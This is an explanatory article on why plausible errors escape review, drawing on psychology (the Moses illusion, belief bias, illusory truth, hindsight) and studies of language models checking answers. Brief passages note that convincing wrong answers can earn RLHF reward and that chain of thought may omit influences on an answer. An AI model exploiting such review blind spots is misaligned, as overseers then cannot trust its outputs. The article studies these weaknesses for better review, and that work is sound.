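# Plausible errors in AI outputs and human judgement: why they are missed and how to find them

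## What plausible errors are and how missed errors are counted

A plausible error is a wrong answer or decision that fits what the reviewer expects, so it doesn't look like it needs checking. An obvious error is easy to notice because it contradicts common knowledge or makes a test fail. Whether an error is plausible or obvious depends partly on the reviewer. For example, a pharmacist may notice a wrong drug dose that looks normal to everyone else. People make both kinds of error, and so do the AI systems that now draft text, code and analysis for people to review.

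A trick question from psychology shows how people miss a plausible error but catch an implausible one. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody makes this mistake when the question names Nixon instead. Both names are equally wrong, but Moses is more plausible because he is also a biblical figure. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a similar substitution. The students were warned that some questions might have no answer, and they could choose "can't say" every time. They still answered 49% of the altered questions as if they were correct. In later experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced this effect only slightly.

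Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A hiring manager who misreads a date on one application has made a slip. A bias is an error or preference that leans the same way across many cases, such as rating graduates of one university half a point too high year after year. A bias isn't necessarily unfair; a kitchen scale that always reads ten grams heavy is biased too. A small bias can do more harm than a large slip, because biases don't cancel out over many decisions as slips tend to. It is also harder to spot, because a rating half a point too high is believable for any single applicant, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

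### Why trusting what sounds right usually works

People would get very little done if they stopped relying on plausibility and checked every claim. Suppose one believable claim in a hundred is wrong, checking a claim takes ten minutes, and repairing the damage from acting on a wrong one takes two hours. Checking all hundred claims would take nearly 17 hours and save two. The result is different if a missed error could kill someone or bring down a bridge, but most claims people meet in a day have much lower stakes.

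Brashier and Marsh argue in *Judging Truth*, a review of the psychology of belief, that accepting a new claim by default is a reasonable bet because most of what people hear in daily life is true. Claims that fit what a person already remembers are more likely to be true than claims that clash with it. A feeling of familiarity is also some evidence of truth, because people hear the true version of a fact (Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina) more often than any particular false one (La Paz, Lima, Montevideo). In Brashier and Marsh's own experiments, people who saw an ambiguous claim for the first time leaned towards "true", but by only 0.30 of a point on a six-point scale.

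The shortcut works on average, but it fails predictably when a false claim fits the reviewer's memory and sounds familiar, because the reviewer then accepts it as easily as a true one. In a similar error that psychologists call belief bias, people accept a logical argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not that conclusion follows from the premises.

Accepting a claim because it is believable works well where believable claims are mostly true, and less well where a person or process produces them largely regardless of whether they are true.

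### Language models, chain of thought and RLHF

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) describes how the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, and how a simple rule then picks one. This process does not check whether the resulting sentence is true.

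Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Writing out the steps often helps the model solve hard problems, and it gives a reviewer more to inspect than the answer alone. However, the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare or score answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Like other reviewers, raters can miss errors, so a wrong answer that convinces them can earn the same reward as a right one.

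### Counting hits and misses

Reviewers can't say how many errors they missed, because a missed error looks the same to them as a correct item. Counting misses requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the reviewer being tested. With ground truth, every reviewed item falls into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer flags it as wrong | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
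| **Item is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item is correct** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags: hits divided by hits plus misses. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes. In the Moses experiment, "can't say" plays the part of a flag. The students chose it on 39% of the altered questions and on 11% of the sound ones, which gives a detection rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 11%. (Some of the misses were plain ignorance. In a separate test of the same facts, students got about 70% right.)

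You can learn very little about a reviewer from a detection rate alone, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such judgements, therefore measures sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer distinguishes errors from correct work, and the criterion is how readily they call something an error.

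The theory pictures each item as giving the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impressions from correct items form one bell curve, and those from wrong items form a second curve, of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer draws a line somewhere on the scale and flags whatever falls beyond it. The position of that line, counted from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, written c. Both follow from the two rates:

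d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to say "wrong".

Suppose one reviewer, Anna, catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items, while another, Ben, catches 80% and wrongly flags 21%. Both have a d′ of about 1.65, which means they are equally good at telling errors from correct items. Ben catches more errors because he flags items more readily, as shown by his c of close to zero compared with Anna's 0.82, but somebody has to deal with his false alarms. An employer who told Anna to flag items more readily could get Ben's results from her without improving her ability to tell errors from correct items.

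People trying to detect lies are an example of reviewers with very little sensitivity. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people without special training correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If a lie counts as the error, the detection rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 39%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.2. These people called about 57% of all messages true, a tendency researchers call truth bias. The tendency can reverse in other settings. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of over 190,000 participants, mostly on misinformation in digital media, in which readers rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. People shift their criterion with the setting, but shifting it does not improve their ability to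 tell true from false.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating how these numbers change as errors become more believable, with a language model as the reviewer. A second model wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions: a plausible one from the same category as the correct answer, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from another subject altogether. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model from 2025, then judged each answer correct or incorrect. It also judged its own answers, which were labelled "the candidate's answer" so that nothing marked them as its own.

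| Wrong answer on show | Detection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another subject | 98% | 5.08 | 0.14 |
| Right topic, clearly wrong | 89% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Plausible alternative | 69% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| The model's own mistake | 41% | 1.78 | 1.14 |

(Kumaran and colleagues treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, so their c has the opposite sign.) The questions were the same in every row, and the detection rate fell from 98% to 69% as the planted answers became more believable. The model's own mistakes were detected least often. This makes sense because a model's wrong answer is the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

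The model accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition, so its false alarm rate never went above 3%. Its threshold for rejecting an answer therefore hardly moved, which is evidence against reading the rise in c as growing leniency. Instead, c rose because the believable wrong answers were closer to the correct ones, which shifted the midpoint from which c is measured. At least for this model on trivia, a plausible error is missed mainly because it resembles a right answer, and telling the model to be stricter would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

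### What review leaves behind

In this invented example, an office reviews 1,000 outputs once. Of these, 60 contain obvious errors and 40 contain plausible ones. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 25% of the plausible ones, and somebody fixes every error caught.

| | Before review | Caught | Left after review | Share of errors before | Share of errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
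| **Obvious errors** | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60% | 17% |
| **Plausible errors** | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 83% |
| **All errors** | 100 | 64 | 36 | 100% | 100% |

The review cut the share of faulty outputs from 10% to 3.6%. Plausible errors rose from 40% of all errors to 83% of those that remained, even though no new ones were added, because review catches a smaller proportion of plausible errors than of other errors.

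The reviewer misses 75% of plausible errors and 10% of obvious ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of plausible to obvious errors by 75/10, or 7.5. The ratio starts at 40 to 60 and ends at 30 to 6. Any reviewer who is better at catching obvious errors than plausible ones will raise the share of plausible errors among those that remain. Catching more of the obvious errors raises that share further. If a reviewer caught 99% of obvious errors and still 25% of plausible ones, 98% of the remaining errors would be plausible.

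A customer who notices only glaring mistakes will find about 6 in the finished batch and estimate the error rate at 0.6%, when it is six times that. The reviewer's record is misleading too. The reviewer caught 64% of the errors in the original batch, but with the same skills would be expected to catch only 36% of those left in the finished batch, because most of the easy ones are gone. An overall detection rate depends on both the reviewer and the mix of errors, so it does not apply to a different mix.

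Boris Beizer's textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) describes a version of this in programming, the pesticide paradox, in which every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method doesn't work against. Beizer adds a second mechanism, which the office example leaves out. Programmers learn from the bugs that testers report and stop making that kind, so bugs are filtered out when the code is written as well as when it is tested, and the better the feedback is, the faster a good set of tests loses its effectiveness.

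Similarly, errors become harder to spot as language models improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers, with each checker writing a chain of thought before its verdict. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues also found fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in solutions from stronger models. In the cases they read closely, a strong model would make one mistake early on and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. These models are well behind the best of 2026, so the exact rates are dated, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Stronger models make fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors is obvious.

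The natural response is to add reviewers. How much that helps depends on whether the new ones miss different things. Gutiérrez gives a formula for the simplest case, in which every flagged error gets fixed and the reviewers are equally good. Let α be the share of outputs that are wrong at the start, b the share of those errors that no reviewer of this kind can see, s the chance that one reviewer catches any other error, and m the number of reviewers, each working independently. The share of outputs still wrong after review is

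α × [b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^m]

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change, so the error rate never falls below α × b. Suppose that in the office example 20 of the 40 plausible errors rest on a belief that everyone in the office shares. Then α is 0.10 and b is 0.20, so the error rate can't fall below 2%, or 20 faulty outputs in 1,000. One reviewer who catches 80% of the other errors leaves 36 faulty outputs. Three such reviewers leave between 20 and 21, so any further reviewers would together remove less than one more and would hardly be worth their salaries.

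The formula overstates how well reviewers do, because colleagues rarely miss errors independently, even outside their shared blind spot. It also takes b as given, but b is hard to measure because it counts errors that nobody in the office has ever flagged. To get below the floor, Gutiérrez advises lowering b itself by bringing in evidence that the existing reviewers don't have: outside expertise, new data, tools or formal proofs.

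## Why believable conclusions get less checking

Most people show belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so experimenters can combine valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion and prove whether each argument is valid.

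Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students all four combinations. One set of materials, with the wording slightly simplified, used these premises:

> No addictive things are cheap.
>
> Some cigarettes are cheap.

Many people would accept the argument "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes." They know that heroin is addictive and isn't a cigarette, but the premises don't mention heroin. The argument is invalid because the premises could both be true and the conclusion false. This would happen if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes were not addictive. Few readers look for such a counterexample when they already know that the conclusion is true.

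The same premises do prove that some cigarettes are not addictive. Some cigarettes are cheap (the second premise) and nothing cheap is addictive (the first), so those cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but people often reject it because they know that cigarettes are addictive. They are right that the conclusion is false, but they miss that the error is in the first premise, which the experimenters had told them to assume was true.

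The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| **Experiment 2** (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| **Experiment 3** (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| **All three, weighted by number of students** | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

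The students answered "no" to 90% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and 29% when it was believable. These are their error detection rates if invalid arguments count as errors. They still used logic to some extent, because they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall.

Other researchers had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but their results had other possible explanations. People often reverse an abstract premise, for instance by reading "all A are B" as also meaning that all B are A. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same when reversed. People also tend to accept conclusions whose wording resembles the premises, so every conclusion had the same form ("some X are not Y"). A separate group of 32 people had rated the conclusions for believability.

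The second and third experiments ruled out more explanations. The premises in the first experiment sat inside passages of about 80 words, which might have distracted the students, but a group who saw only the premises showed the same bias. So did students who solved the problems silently instead of explaining their answers. In the third experiment, the instructions told students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

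### Do people skip the checking?

Evans and colleagues considered a simple explanation, now called selective scrutiny: people accept a conclusion they agree with and analyse the argument only when they disagree. A well-known parallel outside logic is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, described in *Debiasing Reasoning* (Crane, 2015). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read made-up studies of whether it deters crime, and each side tended to judge the methods better in the study that supported its own view.

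Selective scrutiny alone can explain the results of only the first of the three experiments. If people never checked believable conclusions, validity would make no difference to how often they accepted them. In the first experiment, the acceptance rate was 92% for both valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In the second, students accepted 86% of the valid ones and 66% of the invalid ones, and in the third, 91% and 67%, so many of them must have taken some notice of the logic.

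Some of the students also thought aloud while they worked. If selective scrutiny were the explanation, those who began with the conclusion should have gone back to the premises much more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable. They went back on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones, a difference far too small to explain the acceptance rates. Belief also influenced students who began with the premises. They accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

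Response times are harder to interpret. *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013) cites experiments in which people spent longer on believable conclusions, the opposite of what selective scrutiny predicts. But in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2017), 157 students took about 350 milliseconds per syllable on syllogisms with believable conclusions. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they took about 550 on valid syllogisms and 700 on invalid ones. In a second experiment, 122 students took longer on unbelievable conclusions only when the syllogism was valid. Response time is also an imperfect measure of checking, since people can spend it looking for reasons to accept what they already believe.

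### Misunderstanding "necessarily"

A second explanation, misinterpreted necessity, is that people don't fully grasp what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of the invalid cigarette argument neither prove nor contradict the conclusion. Someone who thinks a conclusion only has to be consistent with the premises may then judge the argument by whether the conclusion is true.

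This explains why belief has its largest effect on invalid arguments. It also predicts that belief should have no effect on valid arguments, because their conclusions necessarily follow from the premises. That prediction is wrong, since students accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56% of those with unbelievable ones.

Selective processing, a later theory that Trippas describes, accounts for the results better. On this theory, people do examine the premises, but what they look for depends on whether they find the conclusion believable. If they do, they try to imagine a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true. If they don't, they try to imagine one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the invalid arguments in these experiments, both searches can succeed, so people accept the believable conclusions and reject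 the unbelievable ones. Valid arguments have no counterexamples, so careful people should accept even a conclusion they find unbelievable. The theory also includes a general leaning towards believable conclusions to account for the remaining results.

Someone who reasons this way may put as much effort into a believable argument as into an unbelievable one. But with the believable argument, they are looking for a way the conclusion could be right, so they are unlikely to find an error.

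### A change of criterion or of sensitivity?

Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged all of these theories in 2010. They argued that when people believe an argument's conclusion, they need less evidence to call the argument valid (their criterion), but they are no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones (their sensitivity).

Earlier researchers had measured reasoning ability by subtracting the percentage of invalid arguments people accepted from the percentage of valid ones they accepted. In the combined figures from Evans and colleagues, the difference for students was 46 percentage points when the conclusions were unbelievable and 18 points when they were believable. Most theorists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

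The gap between a reviewer's detection rate and false alarm rate can change when only the criterion changes. Anna and Ben, the invented reviewers from the previous section, have the same sensitivity, but the gap is 45 percentage points for Anna and 59 for Ben. An analyst who compared the gaps would wrongly conclude that Ben was the better reviewer.

Dube, Rotello and Heit ran three experiments to separate how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones from how readily they answer "valid". People also rated their confidence in each answer. These ratings show how a person would have answered with a stricter or looser criterion, because someone who only just accepts an argument would have rejected it if they had been a little stricter. Plotting the results for every level of confidence gives a curve whose shape and height show how well the person can tell valid from invalid. The curves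 for believable and unbelievable conclusions were about equally high, so people could tell valid from invalid about equally well in both cases, but they answered "valid" more readily when the conclusion was believable.

The 1983 figures fit this account less well, because both sensitivity and the criterion seem to change. Calculating d′ and c from the combined acceptance rates gives a sensitivity of about 0.65 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones, while the criterion goes from roughly 0.9 to −0.6. But each student solved only four or eight problems, and pooling people who use different criteria can distort d′, so these figures can't settle the question.

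The answer would affect how an employer should deal with believable errors. If belief moves only the criterion, telling reviewers to be stricter about conclusions they like would offset the bias. If belief also lowers sensitivity, stricter reviewers would reject more good work without making up for the checking they skipped.

### Choosing between two arguments

Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, tested belief bias without confidence ratings. They showed people two syllogisms, one valid and one invalid, and asked which was valid. When both conclusions are equally believable, a readiness to accept believable conclusions can't help anyone choose. If belief affects only how readily people accept a conclusion (their criterion), they should do equally well whether both conclusions are believable or both are unbelievable.

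In the first two experiments, they did. Trippas's 2013 thesis gives scores for experiments of this design. People chose correctly on 69% of believable pairs and 71% of unbelievable pairs in one experiment, and on 67% and 69% in another. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the 2014 paper, Trippas and colleagues then changed the procedure so that people could see only one set of premises at a time. People did better on unbelievable conclusions this time, as theories of selective effort predict. In the thesis version, 52 participants scored 77% on unbelievable pairs and 72% on believable ones. That difference only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048), but the researchers found the effect again in two further experiments. The effect depended on people's cognitive ability and on how inclined they were to think analytically.

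In the thesis's side-by-side experiments, belief bias also disappeared when one conclusion in a pair was believable and the other was not, a result that none of the theories predicted. People could have used belief as a shortcut, but they scored 67% whether the believable argument was valid or invalid. Trippas suggests that seeing two similar arguments together draws attention to how their premises differ, whereas people given a single argument tend to start from its conclusion.

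Later evidence is similarly divided. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, support Dube, Rotello and Heit. Across 22 studies with confidence ratings and a total of 993 participants, sensitivity was on average almost identical for believable and unbelievable conclusions. However, Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

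Differences between people may explain part of the disagreement. In one of the 22 studies, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. Among the 111 people who solved at least one, d′ was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Among the 71 who solved none, it was 0.49 and 0.55 respectively. The more reflective people seem to have reasoned better when a conclusion was unbelievable, while the others reasoned poorly either way, and averaging over both groups hides most of this difference.

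Researchers agree that belief moves the criterion when people judge one argument at a time, but they disagree about how often, and for whom, it also lowers sensitivity. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question the contrast between logic and belief on which the debate rests. In theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic, using what you already know isn't automatically a mistake. That is a fair point about everyday life, where people don't have to accept premises they know to be false. It applies less well to a reviewer who has to decide whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion.

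### Instruction and working memory

Stronger instructions about logic reduce belief bias in syllogisms but do not remove it, according to Trippas's review of this research. In 1992, Newstead, Pollard, Evans and Allen found that belief bias went away when instructions stressed logical necessity. Two years later, *Debiasing by instruction* reported an attempt to repeat that result in its first experiment, where the bias persisted despite similar instructions.

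Even when the bias shrinks, people may not be reasoning any better. Crane reports that Heit and Rotello used signal detection methods in 2014 and found that attempts to reduce the bias changed how readily people said "valid" but not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones.

Caravona, Macchi and colleagues are more optimistic in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*. They agree that earlier attempts to reduce the bias often failed or didn't replicate, but they blame the way experimenters phrase the task. Participants became much more accurate after a subtle change to the instructions. If the result holds up, some apparent belief bias comes from people answering a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask.

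Better mental equipment doesn't seem to be enough either. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and a typical test asks people to remember a list of letters while they solve sums. Robison and Unsworth tested whether people with more of it are better at setting their beliefs aside. These were the scores in their two experiments:

| Percentage correct | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
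|---|---|---|
| **Valid, believable** | 87% | 81% |
| **Valid, unbelievable** | 62% | 71% |
| **Invalid, believable** | 50% | 53% |
| **Invalid, unbelievable** | 89% | 82% |

Students with higher working memory capacity solved more syllogisms overall, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.31. But they lost about as much accuracy as everyone else when logic and belief conflicted. The correlations between capacity and the size of this bias ranged from −0.13 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

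Some earlier studies found that more able people were less biased. Robison and Unsworth point out that one of them, by Stanovich and West, used only problems in which logic and belief conflicted, so high scores could reflect better reasoning in general. Another, by Quayle and Ball, had just 32 participants in the relevant experiment. Robison and Unsworth's own measure is also limited because it compares raw percentages, which can't show whether capacity affects sensitivity and the criterion differently.

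Using clever reviewers or giving them a lecture on logic does not reliably remove belief bias. Language models trained on human writing show a similar content effect, in which the plausibility of an argument's content changes how they judge its validity.

### False details in familiar questions

People doing a syllogism task know they are supposed to judge an argument. Many errors, though, appear where nobody has asked the reader to judge anything. When asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark, readers concentrate on the number and treat the false name as background.

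Erickson and Mattson first reported the Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Their participants read the questions aloud before answering, so they hadn't simply misread the name. The leading explanation is that people check whether a question roughly matches what they remember, rather than comparing every word. "Moses", "animals" and "Ark" all fit a familiar Bible story, so readers accept the question and answer it. They notice the error immediately when the name is "Nixon", which doesn't fit the story.

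This works well in conversation, because speakers often mix up names and listeners usually know what they mean, but it also means people can miss a wrong detail that resembles the right one. An accountant asked whether a total has been added up correctly may check every sum and not notice that the figures are from last year. Speckmann and Unkelbach found in their trivia experiment that warnings help less than one might hope.

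In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz printed the question in either a clear font or a faint, script-like one that was harder to read. The share of people who answered "two" was 88% with the clear font and 53% with the difficult one. However, the difficult font also reduced the share of correct answers to a question with nothing wrong in it. Readers had apparently become more suspicious of whatever answer came to mind first, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a change of criterion than an improvement in sensitivity.

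Hard-to-read text may not reliably make people think harder, however. A small 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues suggested that a difficult font helps people solve the trick problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), combined that experiment with 16 others, with more than 7,000 participants in total, and found no benefit. Song and Schwarz studied a different task, but their samples were also small, so the drop from 88% to 53% may overstate the effect.

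### Repetition and ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. Clear print, simple wording and repetition all increase it. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true. When the ease comes from repetition, this is called the illusory truth effect.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered that repeating a plausible statement makes people more confident that it is true, in an experiment reported in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). In three sessions, held two weeks apart, students rated how confident they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true, on a seven-point scale. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false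 statements, while ratings of the new ones showed no such rise.

Knowing the right answer protects people less than one would expect, because they don't always use what they know, as with Moses. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues used false statements such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Reading such a claim once made people rate it as more likely to be true the next time, even when they could correctly name the kilt on a separate test.

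An error that stays in a document through several drafts could become more believable each time people read it. By the fourth draft, everyone on the team has read the wrong figure three times, and it feels like something they know. A colleague who has never seen the document doesn't have that problem, but may still miss a wrong figure that was plausible to begin with.

The effect of repetition has held up much better than the effect of difficult fonts, but it is modest and fades with time. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr tested the same people immediately after they first saw a set of statements, and again a day, a week and a month later. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones each time, but the difference shrank as the delay grew.

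Ease of reading, without repetition, has an even weaker effect on whether people believe a statement. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or blended into it. People judged the more legible statements true slightly more often. Smooth prose may have a similar effect, which is one reason to test how readers respond to chatbots that write equally well whether they are right or wrong.

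Readers who know a subject can guard against the effect of repetition fairly easily, by judging whether a claim is true when they first read it. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh asked some people to make this judgement about each statement instead of, for example, rating how interesting it was. When false statements were repeated later, people who had the relevant knowledge and had used it the first time did not find them more believable because of the repetition. The early check did not help with claims people knew nothing about.

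## Why experience and agreement leave human decisions uncorrected

Organisations usually get second opinions on important decisions and give the hardest cases to people with years of practice. Second opinions help when colleagues make different mistakes, and practice helps when people find out which of their past decisions were wrong. In many professions neither happens, so a bias can last for a whole career.

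### When colleagues share an error

Extra reviewers can't remove an error that they all miss, but their agreement still sounds reassuring. Suppose 10% of a clinic's diagnoses are wrong, and any doctor who gives a second opinion notices 60% of the wrong ones and never objects to a correct one. After three of these doctors approve a diagnosis, it has a 0.7% chance of being wrong if they miss errors independently, but about a 4% chance if they trained together and all miss the same ones. In both cases the patient hears three doctors agree, and can't tell whether they all miss the same errors.

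People may also agree less than they assume. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure how much of "common sense" people share. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an account from their laboratory, describes how 2,046 people each rated 50 claims from a collection of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers then looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims, and most of these groups contained either few people or few claims. This result is partly an estimate, because each person rated only about 1% of the claims and a statistical model filled in the rest. Plain factual claims about the physical world came closest to being common sense for everyone.

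*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives examples from the same data. Among raters, 89% agreed that accountants are good at mathematics and logic, and all of them expected most others to agree. But only 12 of 21 people accepted the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up." The paper also cites checks of common-sense tests for AI systems, in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

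These studies measured agreement, not accuracy, but they are a reason to be careful when someone in a meeting calls a decision common sense and nobody objects. The others may privately disagree. If they do agree, they may all have picked up the idea from the same source.

### Obvious once you know the answer

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a huge study of US troops in the Second World War, and listed some of its findings. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, reproduces three of them:

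- Educated soldiers had more psychological symptoms than less educated ones.
- Men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities.
- Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

Lazarsfeld listed statements that readers might think too obvious to be worth paying to research, then revealed that every one was the opposite of what the researchers had found. One statement was that rural men were happier, which readers could easily explain by saying these men were used to hard work and rough living. The real findings are just as easy to explain. City men were in fact happier, and readers could say this was because they were already used to crowds and to taking orders from a boss.

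Lazarsfeld made his point to readers without measuring anything. Wong later tested the idea with findings about school teaching, in *Research on Teaching* (1995), and people tended to call the reversed findings obvious too. If a claim and its opposite both seem obvious, that feeling can't help anyone choose between them.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using accounts of events that few people knew about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some readers were told no outcome, while others were told one of several possible outcomes, true or false. Readers thought an outcome had been more likely if they had been told it happened, and most didn't notice that this had influenced them.

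A manager who feels that she knew all along that a project would fail sees nothing to learn from the failure, even if she approved the project. Hindsight bias can also make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for a flood precaution. About a quarter of those who had only the information available beforehand thought the city should pay. Of those told that the city hadn't paid and had then flooded, 57% called it negligent.

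The outcome of a single decision is therefore a poor guide to whether the decision was right. A judge might release a hundred defendants, estimating that each has a 10% risk of missing their court date. If the estimate is right, about ten will miss it, and none of those ten releases was necessarily a mistake. But if forty miss it, the judge has underestimated the risk.

### Seeing bias in other people

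People who know about biases like these mostly expect to find them in others. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) described eight well-documented biases to Stanford students without using the word "bias". One was taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and other people showed each tendency, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly).

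| Average rating | Themselves | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight biases, compared with the average American** (24 students) | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| **Eight biases, compared with classmates** (30 students) | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| **Three familiar failings, compared with classmates** (the same 30) | 5.68 | 5.05 |

Although students at a selective university might reason better than the average American, as they believe, they can't all be right that they are less biased than their average classmate.

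The three familiar failings were procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Students admitted to these at least as readily as they attributed them to others, which suggests that the blind spot isn't just vanity. People notice when they procrastinate, but not when they judge evidence unfairly. Pronin and colleagues repeated the survey with 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, adding more biases to separate the two explanations. Vanity was still hard to rule out, because the biases that people rarely notice in themselves were mostly the ones that reflect badly on them.

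In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this bias could have affected their ratings, but they insisted that the ratings were accurate.

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. People look for their own biases by introspection, which finds little because bias usually works outside awareness. They also feel that they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is biased. This second reason makes it harder for colleagues to correct each other, because someone who alone spots a shared error is likely to look biased to the rest.

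Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people who scored higher on cognitive tests had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Experience may not help either. For *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* (2018), Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand professionals who evaluate people's mental health for courts. More of them saw bias in their peers' judgements than in their own, and the more experienced ones were less likely to consider bias a concern in their own work. The survey didn't test how biased they were, so their confidence may have been justified, but people who don't expect to find a bias are unlikely to look for one.

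### What a judge never finds out

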